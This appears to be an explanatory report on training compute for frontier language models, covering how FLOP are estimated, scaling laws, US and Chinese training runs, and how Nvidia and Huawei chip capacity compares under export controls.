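# Training compute at the AI frontier, and whether chip gaps between countries predict capability gaps

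## What training compute is, and the three gaps that get confused

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce one AI model. The research group Epoch AI estimates in its *Trends in AI* dashboard that training compute for leading language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Training runs on specialised chips, and Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones. The United States restricts their sale to China, and Chinese developers rely partly on domestic substitutes, chiefly from Huawei.

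Those substitutes are far behind. Huawei's main chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, has about half the speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, therefore put Huawei about four years behind on chips and estimate that its total 2026 output will supply roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia's. Chinese models trail American ones by far less, roughly four to eight months on most measurements. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a lag of about eight months in spring 2026, and Epoch AI finds an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a low of four and one outlier of fourteen.

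*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that American export controls exist to slow Chinese AI and that restricting chips is only a means to that end. The value of the controls therefore depends on how much a chip shortage holds back models. Forecasters also rely on the link between chips and models, because chip makers publish roadmaps years ahead and AI developers mostly do not.

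### What happens in a training run

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, used to predict the next token in a text. A token is usually a word or part of a word. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are random too. During training, computers run the model on a batch of text, compare each prediction with the token that actually came next, calculate which small change to each parameter would have reduced the error, and make those changes. A training run repeats this cycle over trillions of tokens and, for a leading model, uses tens of thousands of chips.

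Learning to predict text in this way is pre-training, the first and usually the longest stage. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes it as training a predictor, or equivalently a compressor, on a very large body of data. The equivalence holds because anyone who can predict a text well needs to store only the surprises. Researchers measure success by the loss, which is the average size of the prediction error on text that the model has not seen. Lower is better. (Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale.)

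Post-training follows. The developer shows the model examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the computers adjust its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that this stage teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful assistant, and that the pre-training loss measures none of this. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

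Pre-training can take far more compute than post-training. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2.66 million chip-hours to pre-train its V3 model and only about 5,000 for post-training, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The pre-training figure is close to the total training compute for a model like V3, but it may be well below the total for a model that has had extensive reinforcement learning.

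### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or a multiplication, used to train a model. Chip speed is a rate, measured in FLOP per second, and headlines often confuse the two. By convention, training compute includes only the run that produced the finished model, not failed runs or experiments.

Few developers publish the total, but outsiders can often work it out from two numbers:

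C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters used for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training run. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) made the rule standard. Kaplan, the paper's lead author, is now chief science officer at Anthropic.

The 6 is the number of operations the computer does for each parameter when one token passes through the model in training. *CWM* (2025), a paper on an open model for writing code, gives the derivation. To make the prediction, the computer multiplies the parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. It then works backward through the model to find the corrections, which takes two calculations of about that size, or four more operations. One finds how the error depends on the parameter. The other finds how the error depends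 on the input, because that input came from an earlier layer whose parameters also need correcting.

The rule leaves out attention, the part of the model that compares each token with the others in the same passage. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, also ignored it because it typically took less than a tenth of the total compute. In a standard model, attention takes about S/(12d) as much compute as everything else, where S is the passage length in tokens and d is the model's width, the count of numbers it uses to represent each token. At a width of 8,000, attention adds about 4 per cent for passages of 4,000 tokens and roughly doubles the total for passages of 100,000. Developers do most of their pre-training on short passages, so the rule is good enough for most purposes.

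GPT-3 had 174.6 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion, or 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. This matches the figure in the GPT-3 paper.

DeepSeek-V3 needs one more idea, because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model splits many of its layers into separate blocks, the experts, and a small component, the router, sends each token to only a few of them. In DeepSeek-V3 the router picks 8 experts out of 256, and one further expert handles every token. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) puts the result at 37 billion active parameters out of 671 billion, about one eighteenth. The idle experts still take up memory, but they do no arithmetic for that token. Only the active parameters belong in the formula:

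6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI lists the model at 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations. Someone who used the total parameter count by mistake would get 6 × 10²⁵ and think DeepSeek had used eighteen times as much compute as it did. A chip running constantly at 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about 104 years for the run, and 10,000 such chips would need just under four days. Real runs take several times longer because no chip works at its peak speed all the time.

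Reinforcement learning needs a different count because the model generates its own training material. Generating an answer takes a forward pass, at 2 operations per parameter per token, and learning from it takes the usual 6. Many developers also run a frozen copy of the model over each answer to measure how far the new version has drifted, which adds another 2. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts all three, for a total of 10. In distillation, one model learns from the outputs or judgements of a stronger one, so the stronger model's parameters count too. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) adds 2 operations per parameter of the stronger model for every token that model scores. Outsiders rarely know how many tokens these steps used, so published totals are most reliable for pre-training.

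### Why more compute helps, and why it helps less each time

Kaplan and colleagues trained many small language models in 2020, from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion, on datasets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss fell along a smooth curve as the compute rose, and the fit held over many orders of magnitude. The proportions of the model, such as its depth against its width, made little difference. Researchers call regularities of this kind scaling laws. For compute, spent on a model of the best size for the budget, the law they found was

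L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where L is the loss and C₀ is a constant. The exponent is small, so the returns are modest. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 3.4 per cent, and multiplying it by ten lowers the loss by about 11 per cent. If a model starts with a loss of 100 (in arbitrary units), ten times the compute brings it to 89, a hundred times to 79 and a thousand times to 71.

An informal explanation is that even a small model learns spelling, grammar and the best-known facts early, because they appear in almost every batch of training text. The remaining patterns are rarer, such as an unusual chemical name, a particular step in a proof, or a quirk of some programming library. Each accounts for a tiny part of the total error, appears rarely, and takes up parameters to store. Further progress therefore needs both more text and a larger model, and compute grows with the product of the two.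 Kaplan and colleagues found that increasing only one of them soon brings diminishing returns. The curve is smooth because the loss averages over an immense number of these patterns, even if the model masters some of them suddenly.

Capability grows roughly with the logarithm of compute, so multiplying compute by a given factor produces about the same improvement wherever the developer starts. This matters when comparing countries. A developer with a tenth of its rival's compute is behind by the improvement that a tenfold increase produces, which does not mean it has a tenth of its rival's capability.

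Loss and usefulness are different things, so the link between them needs separate evidence. Some comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that Epoch AI fits to the results of many tests. The best score has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while training compute has grown fivefold each year. This is the pattern we would see if the score rose with the logarithm of compute. The evidence is weak, though, because methods also improved over the same years. The index rose by only 6 points a year for models without reasoning training, which suggests that a fivefold increase in compute does not always add the same number of points.

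The loss has also begun falling faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) compared 13 OpenAI models on the same sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Steady growth in compute along an unchanging scaling curve cannot produce that acceleration. Either OpenAI's pre-training runs suddenly became much larger or its methods improved, and quite possibly both.

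Algorithmic progress means improvements in method or data that reduce the compute needed for a given capability. To put these improvements on the same scale as hardware, researchers use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a reference date. Suppose developers in 2026 need a fifth of the operations that the same result took in 2024. A 2026 run of 10²⁵ FLOP then has an effective compute of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 terms. A developer with fewer chips can therefore match one with more by using better methods, and a scaling law in raw FLOP would not account for this.

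### Chips, compute and models

Claims that China is "behind in AI" can refer to its chips, the computing power its developers can use, or its models. These gaps differ in size and are measured in different units.

The gap between chips is often stated as a chip lag, which is the time since the leading chip maker shipped a chip as fast as the follower's best one today. Four years understates Huawei's lag, since its best chip is only half as fast as the one Nvidia shipped four years ago. The cause is largely political. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) explains that US rules bar Chinese firms from having advanced AI chips made at foreign factories such as TSMC's in Taiwan. Restrictions on manufacturing equipment also hold back the factories in China.

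A developer with slower chips can match a rival's training run by using more chips or training for longer. Suppose one developer has 10,000 fast chips and another has access to chips that are half as fast. The second developer can buy 20,000 of them to get the same number of operations per second on paper, or use 10,000 and train for twice as long. Either way, it can perform the same 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations and get the same model.

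Using twice as many chips at half the speed has several drawbacks. If the slower chip costs more than half as much as the faster one, each operation is more expensive, and if it draws more than half as much power, each operation uses more electricity. The chips must also exchange their corrections after every batch, and doubling their number adds traffic and waiting. Epoch AI notes that the arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for data, which lowers utilisation, the share of peak speed that does useful work. If utilisation is 40 per cent on the fast chips and 30 per cent on the slow ones, the rival needs nearly 27,000 chips instead of 20,000. Breakdowns also become more frequent. If each chip fails once in 50,000 hours, a cluster of 10,000 loses one every five hours and a cluster of 20,000 loses one every two and a half, and a failure can send the whole run back to its last saved state.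 These problems are serious, but they don't make training on slower chips impossible. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for at least the next few years, but does not rule out their training on weaker domestic ones, at extra cost, when Western chips are hard to get.

The rival can buy only as many chips as are made. Huawei produces about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, so for China as a whole, the shortage of chips compounds the weakness of each chip.

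The gap in usable computing power is a compute ratio, the leader's compute divided by the follower's, and its size depends on what is being compared. Between Nvidia and Huawei in 2026, it is about 7 per chip, 3.4 per dollar and 25 for the year's output. None of these is the ratio between an American and a Chinese developer, because Chinese companies also own Nvidia chips. CSIS projected that at the end of 2025 China would have 1.9 million Huawei chips and 2.7 million American-designed chips, all of the latter modified for the Chinese market. CSIS also argues that a national total doesn't determine whether China can train a leading model, because one well-supplied laboratory is enough and China could concentrate its chips there. It expects concentrating chips to stop working once a single model takes millions of them. The ratio between single training runs bears most directly on capability,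 and it is among the hardest to observe.

The gap between models, or capability lag, is the time between the leader and the follower reaching the same measured capability. Developers release models at intervals and scores seldom match exactly, so the measured lag depends on the method. For example, if a Chinese model scores 145 today, and the American frontier reached 143 eight months ago and then jumped to 147 five months ago, the lag is eight months when measured from the lower American score and five months from the higher one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's releases and measure the distance between the lines. Some published figures compare different groups. The four-month average that Epoch AI reports for 2026 is the lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download, behind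 closed ones, though it is easy to misread as the lag of Chinese models behind American ones.

CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026, but the version of the Ascend 950 with faster memory was not due until the last quarter of that year. The eight-month lag CAISI measured therefore doesn't reflect any effect the chip may have on Chinese AI.

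## Estimates of the compute used in frontier training runs

Most leading American developers publish neither the compute used to train their models nor the numbers needed to calculate it. In Epoch AI's table of models, the compute entry is blank for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, three of the strongest American models of late 2025. DeepSeek, Moonshot and several other Chinese companies release their models' weights and often report parameter and training token counts, so outsiders know much more about their training runs. Most of the uncertainty in any ratio of American to Chinese training compute therefore comes from the American figures.

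### How outsiders estimate a run

When a developer reports a model's active parameters (N) and training tokens (D), the formula 6 × N × D gives an estimate of training compute. Epoch AI prefers this method in *Estimation*, the guide to its database, because it doesn't require guessing how efficiently the chips ran.

Without those numbers, an estimate can start from the hardware:

C = number of chips × training time in seconds × peak speed per chip × utilisation

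Large runs typically reach a utilisation of 30 to 50 per cent. GPT-4 shows how the method works. The research firm SemiAnalysis analysed leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained the model on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. An A100 has a peak speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At that speed, 25,000 of them would perform 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 95 days. A utilisation of one third reduces that to 2.1 × 10²⁵, which is the figure in Epoch AI's database. The usual range of utilisation gives 1.9 to 3.2 × 10²⁵, but the leaked data is a bigger source of uncertainty than the utilisation.

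The two methods can be checked against each other using DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek spent 2.66 million chip-hours on pre-training, using the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same arithmetic speed, about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers. At full speed, the chips would have performed 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations in that time. Counting parameters and tokens gives 3.3 × 10²⁴, which implies 34 per cent utilisation, well within the normal range. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak speed is twice as high, so utilisation measured against that peak was about 17 per cent. All the inputs come from DeepSeek, so the check shows only that its account is consistent.

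For some models, the only clue to training compute is the reported cost. Willison (2025) relayed a message from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars and was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model. If the cost was $40 million and an H100 rented for $2 an hour, the money would buy 20 million chip-hours, which yield 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. However, "a few tens of millions" could easily mean half or twice as much. Epoch AI used comments like these to derive a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

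The last resort is to infer compute from test scores. For each test, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute it knows. It then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the score of the model in question, and takes the median across tests. To check the method, it hid the true compute of known models one at a time and tried to recover it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.0.

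Epoch AI's estimates were too high for all three Chinese models, at 4.6 times the true compute for DeepSeek-V2, 1.9 times for Qwen-2.5 72B and 1.1 times for Qwen-2. Three models are a small sample, but we would expect overestimates for a developer with efficient methods, because the curve maps higher scores to more compute. Using such estimates to show that compute predicts scores is also partly circular, since the estimates are derived from scores, and Epoch AI advises leaving them out of that kind of analysis.

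### How wide the errors are

Epoch AI labels most estimates "Confident", "Likely" or "Speculative". The labels mean that the true value has a 90 per cent chance of being within a factor of 3, 10 or about 31 of the estimate, respectively. An estimate is still Confident if only the utilisation figure is missing, because the plausible range for utilisation is narrow. It may drop to Likely if the number format is also unknown, and it is usually Speculative if the chips and the training time are guesses.

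| Model | Developer | Release | Estimate (FLOP) | Label | Range the label implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 2.1 × 10²⁴ to 2.1 × 10²⁶ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 1.1 × 10²⁴ to 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | Likely | 3.5 × 10²⁵ to 3.5 × 10²⁷ |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 1.6 × 10²⁵ to 1.6 × 10²⁸ |
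| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 2.1 × 10²⁴ to 2.1 × 10²⁷ |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 4.7 × 10²³ to 4.7 × 10²⁶ |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 4.2 × 10²³ to 4.2 × 10²⁵ |

Taken literally, the range for GPT-5 is so wide that it includes the estimates for both DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4. But the confidence labels probably overstate the doubt about compute. Each label reflects the least certain of three quantities (compute, parameters and dataset size), so a model can be labeled Speculative because nobody knows its parameter count, even if its compute is fairly clear. The size of a developer's chip fleet also limits how large a run can have been. Epoch AI's revisions have been modest. It lowered its estimates by about a quarter for both Grok 3 (from 4.6 to 3.5 × 10²⁶) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet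 (from 3.6 to 2.7 × 10²⁵).

### Fivefold growth a year

A threefold error matters a great deal when comparing two models, but much less when measuring a trend over several years. To measure the trend, Epoch AI uses language models that were among the five largest by training compute when they were released. It estimates that training compute for these models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which means it has doubled every 5.2 months and increased roughly 10,000-fold in total. The 90 per cent interval is fourfold to sixfold a year. Fivefold growth takes 5.7 years to produce a 10,000-fold increase. Over the same period, fourfold growth produces an increase of about 2,800-fold and sixfold growth about 28,000-fold.

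Some earlier estimates of the growth rate were higher and others lower. OpenAI's *AI and Compute*, published in 2018 by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, found a doubling every 3.4 months since 2012, or more than elevenfold growth a year. Its data covered a small number of record-setting systems and ended with an exceptionally large one, DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero. In 2022, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues gathered data on over a hundred systems and found much slower growth, about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2022. Two years later, with more models in the database, the group raised its recommended figure to four- to fivefold a year. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* reports growth in that range for notable models, frontier models, top language models and the best models of leading companies.

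The choice of models explains part of the remaining difference. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010 across notable AI models of every kind, including image recognition systems. The fivefold figure covers only the largest language models and a shorter period.

All these rates describe the largest runs, which don't always produce the best models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Over the same period, the compute used in the largest runs grew more than twentyfold.

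### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

A developer can raise training compute by using more chips, longer runs or faster chips. Epoch AI fitted a trend to each for models released since 2018. The number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of runs 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about two fifths of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for a quarter. Together, the three trends imply that compute grew 3.6-fold a year, somewhat below the 4.2-fold that Epoch AI measured directly, because developers don't report all three numbers for the same models. Utilisation may also have improved by about 10 per cent a year, but only 22 models had usable figures.

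Faster chips were the smallest of the three sources. A developer whose chips had not improved since 2018 could still have increased its compute 2.6-fold a year from the other two, if it could get enough chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) likewise attributes the growth mainly to larger clusters, which now contain more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and use as much power as a medium-sized city. A country with weak chips may therefore be limited more by how many it can make or import than by the speed of each one.

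Part of the increase in chip speed comes from lower-precision arithmetic. A chip can perform more operations per second on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones, and Epoch AI counts an operation on either as one FLOP. Two training runs with the same total FLOP may therefore have used different levels of precision.

Longer runs can't continue to supply a third of the growth. For the largest language models since 2020, Epoch AI finds that training time has grown by about 1.4-fold a year, and it calculates that runs of more than about nine months waste effort. The reason is that a developer that starts later can use better methods and better chips. Suppose the release date is fixed, the run lasts L years, and the developer keeps the methods and chips it had at the start. If the effective compute that a given budget buys per day grows at a continuous rate g, the effective compute of the finished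 model is proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

For a training run with a fixed end date, effective compute is largest when the run's length in years, L, equals 1/g, where g is the continuous annual growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and hardware performance per dollar combined. Epoch AI's central estimates are that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result threefold a year and that hardware performance per dollar rises 1.35-fold. Together that is a 4.05-fold improvement a year, so g is the natural logarithm of 4.05, or about 1.4, and the best length is about 8.6 months. Starting a month later makes every remaining day of training about 12 per cent more productive, which outweighs losing a twelfth of a twelve-month run but not a quarter of a four-month run.

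The 90 per cent interval for the limit on run length is 6 to 14 months. Epoch AI expects the largest runs to reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Developers can relax the limit by adding new chips partway through a run. Once runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute falls from fivefold to about 3.6-fold unless clusters expand faster to compensate.

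The same formula shows that a developer with poor hardware can gain little by training for longer. If chips stopped improving but algorithms continued to, the best run length would rise only from 8.6 to 10.9 months. Most of the gain from waiting to start a run comes from better algorithms, which a developer with old chips can also use.

### The largest American runs

GPT-3 used 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ in March 2023, an increase of about 4.5-fold a year. xAI's Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ in July 2025, 24 times as much as GPT-4 had used 2.3 years earlier, or growth of about 3.9-fold a year. This is slightly below Epoch AI's interval, but two uncertain estimates are a poor test of it. The rate would be 2.4-fold a year if Grok 4 used a third of the estimated compute, and 6.3-fold if it used three times the estimate.

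xAI accounts for the two largest estimates in the table. Without Grok 3 and Grok 4, the record would look very different, because OpenAI went the other way. It had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT generation, so GPT-5 should have needed around 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate is 6.6 × 10²⁵, only three times GPT-4, and the group thinks it very likely that GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, used more.

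That conclusion depends on how much compute was used to train GPT-4.5, and estimates differ by a factor of up to ten. tmychow's blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* puts its pre-training compute at ten times GPT-4's, or about 2 × 10²⁶. A forum post, *How to update if pre-training is dead*, gives 100 to 200 times the compute of DeepSeek-R1, or 3 to 6 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI's earlier estimate from test scores was 6.4 × 10²⁵, slightly less than its figure for GPT-5. The estimate from test scores deserves the least weight because it compares a model with its most efficient contemporaries, which makes a large run with ordinary methods look smaller than it was.

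OpenAI probably used a smaller run because post-training had become a better use of compute. Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The techniques behind reasoning models, introduced around September 2024, made extra post-training far more productive. Epoch AI estimates that they let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold and still get the same performance. In its example, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now needs $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

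OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI argues that the company lacked the time. Reinforcement learning takes many experiments, each of which is slower and more expensive on a larger model, and good training tasks take months to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. OpenAI was also short of chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would probably have used around half of them for three months, when the company also needed them to serve users and run experiments.

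GPT-5 is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI had lost interest in compute. Epoch AI estimates from press reports of OpenAI's projections that the company's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The saving in training compute was also a one-off. By one estimate, developers could scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. If it started at 1 per cent of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training after eight months, and further growth would then require as much compute as growth in pre-training. For these reasons, Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

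Public estimates for 2026 are scarce. In September, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known, fourteen months after the model's release. If training compute had kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run would by then have used about 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The absence of a larger known run may mean that growth has slowed or that developers have disclosed too little for anyone to estimate their newer runs.

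An informal estimate puts the training compute of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. It assumes a cluster of 200,000 H100s or the equivalent in Amazon's Trainium chips, three months of pre-training, 40 per cent utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, at 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each H100. Multiplying these gives 1.2 × 10²⁷. The cluster size is inferred from a guess at how much electrical power a leading AI company had in late 2025, and the other inputs are round numbers typical of large runs. Assuming 16-bit arithmetic would halve the estimate. If the estimate is right, the largest known run grew about 2.6-fold in roughly a year, which is well short of fivefold, though You's prediction that no run would reach 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027 was still wrong.

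### Chinese runs beside them

Most of the well-documented Chinese runs used between 3 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 used 3.4 × 10²⁴ in December 2024, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking used 4.2 × 10²⁴ eleven months later, an increase of less than a quarter. Z.ai's GLM-4.5 used 4.4 × 10²⁴, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B used 4.8 × 10²⁴. The estimate for Alibaba's larger Qwen3-Max is higher, at 1.5 × 10²⁵, but it is rated Speculative.

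The newest estimate is for Moonshot's Kimi K3, which activates 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, the analyst Ryan Cunningham (2026) estimates that its pre-training used about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Moonshot has not disclosed how many tokens it trained on, so Cunningham assumed 35 trillion, the number that another Chinese company, Meituan, reported for its LongCat 2.0 model. With that token count, the plain 6 × N × D rule gives 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The same rule gives 9.4 × 10²⁴ if K3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, as Kimi K2 did, and 3.7 × 10²⁵ if it trained on 60 trillion.

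The table below compares these runs with the largest American run for which an estimate existed at the time.

| Date | Chinese run (FLOP) | Largest American run (FLOP) | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, 3.4 × 10²⁴ | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 15 |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max, 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Grok 4, 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 33 |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Grok 4, 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 119 |
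| Mid-2026 | Kimi K3, 2.4 × 10²⁵ | Grok 4, 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 21 |
| Mid-2026 | Kimi K3, 2.4 × 10²⁵ | Mythos 5, 1.3 × 10²⁷ (informal) | 54 |

The ratio fluctuates because the Chinese column contains well-known models, which were not always the country's largest. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had listed ByteDance's Doubao-pro at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, calculated from its parameter and token counts. That is more than seven times the compute used for DeepSeek-V3 and about the same as for Kimi K3 a year later. With Doubao-pro as the Chinese model, the ratio was 20 when Grok 4 came out.

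The gap between the largest American and Chinese training runs widened sharply in early 2025, when Grok 3 used seven times as much compute as any earlier American model. It is unclear whether the gap has widened since. On the better-supported estimates, the ratio of American to Chinese compute stayed at about 20 from mid-2025 to mid-2026. If the Mythos 5 estimate is right, it has risen to more than 50. An undisclosed Chinese run larger than the known ones would lower the ratio, and American models with no compute estimate could raise it.

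The ratio is also much smaller if we compare leading models instead of the largest runs. Grok 4 was not clearly better than GPT-5, which used far less compute. GPT-5 used 16 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking and 4.4 times as much as Qwen3-Max. Forecasters explaining a capability gap should probably start from these lower ratios, since much of the compute in xAI's runs produced no visible lead.

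If capability depended only on training compute, even the lower ratios would be hard to reconcile with a lag of months. Kimi K3 was trained with roughly as much compute as GPT-4, a model more than three years older. Chinese developers evidently get far more capability from each operation than OpenAI did in 2023, but so do American developers, as GPT-5 showed.

### Growth in chip sales

The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with fivefold for the compute used in the largest training runs. It grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived and developers rushed to buy it after the release of ChatGPT. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

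If the largest run grows fivefold a year and chip sales grow only 2.5-fold, the run's share of new chips doubles each year. This can continue for some time because the share is still small. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the computing power of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. At 40 per cent utilisation, that fleet could perform about 2 × 10²⁸ operations a year in 16-bit arithmetic. A run the size of Grok 4 would need a little over 2 per cent of that. If OpenAI's fleet grew only as fast as chip sales while its largest run grew fivefold a year from that size, the run would take more than half of the fleet's annual capacity within five years, leaving little for experiments and users.

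Leading developers have so far increased their compute faster than the world total by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, or roughly fourfold a year. This growth seems to be continuing, since Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the increase in compute spending in November 2026 at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of global AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If their fleets grow fourfold a year and the world's total grows 2.5-fold, their share will rise by a factor of 1.6 each year. Starting from a quarter of the total, they would need every AI chip in the world after about three years, leaving none for Google, Meta or China.

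Cost also limits the growth of training compute. Training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year and performance per dollar about 1.5-fold, which together give the fivefold annual growth in compute. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected that compute growth of 4.6-fold a year would require a single training cluster worth $200 billion by 2030. If investment stalled, the cluster would be worth closer to $30 billion.

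The size of individual data centres also limits training runs. The computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. To sustain fivefold annual growth in training compute, developers would have to spread runs over several sites, use a larger part of each site or train for longer, and run length is already near its limit. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* similarly argues that training compute can grow faster than the world's total computing power only by taking a larger share of it, and that this share cannot rise forever.

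Unless chip production speeds up, growth in the largest runs should eventually fall towards 2.5-fold a year. Chinese developers would then have to increase their own runs 2.5-fold every year to keep the ratio from widening, and by more to catch up. Whether they can depends on how many chips they can make, import or rent.

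## Measurements of chips, chip output and installed computing power

Huawei makes more AI chips than any other Chinese company, so most comparisons of US and Chinese hardware compare Nvidia with Huawei. For 2026, the resulting ratios range from 1 to 26.

| What is compared | Nvidia | Huawei | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip, 4-bit numbers | 13.5 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS | 6.75 |
| Speed per chip, 8-bit numbers | about 5 PFLOPS | 1 PFLOPS | 5 |
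| Memory bandwidth per chip | 8 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 2 |
| Speed per dollar, 4-bit numbers | 0.34 TFLOPS | 0.10 TFLOPS | 3.4 |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 0.2 GB/s | 0.2 GB/s | 1 |
| Chips made in 2026 | 5.9 million | 1.5 million | 4 |
| Computing power made in 2026 | 23 million H100e | 0.88 million H100e | 26 |

A PFLOPS is 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a TFLOPS is a thousandth of that. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read its memory. An H100e (H100-equivalent) is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Most of the figures come from Epoch AI's full study of Huawei's plans, which Somala and Bye summarised.

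The per-chip rows compare the peak speeds of Nvidia's B300 and Huawei's Ascend 950DT. The gap is widest for 4-bit numbers (the FP4 format), which the B300 handles especially fast. With 8-bit numbers, the B300 is about five times as fast as the 950DT. This ratio is the better one for training because developers mostly train with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. The H100 reaches about 2 PFLOPS with 8-bit numbers, twice the speed of the 950DT.

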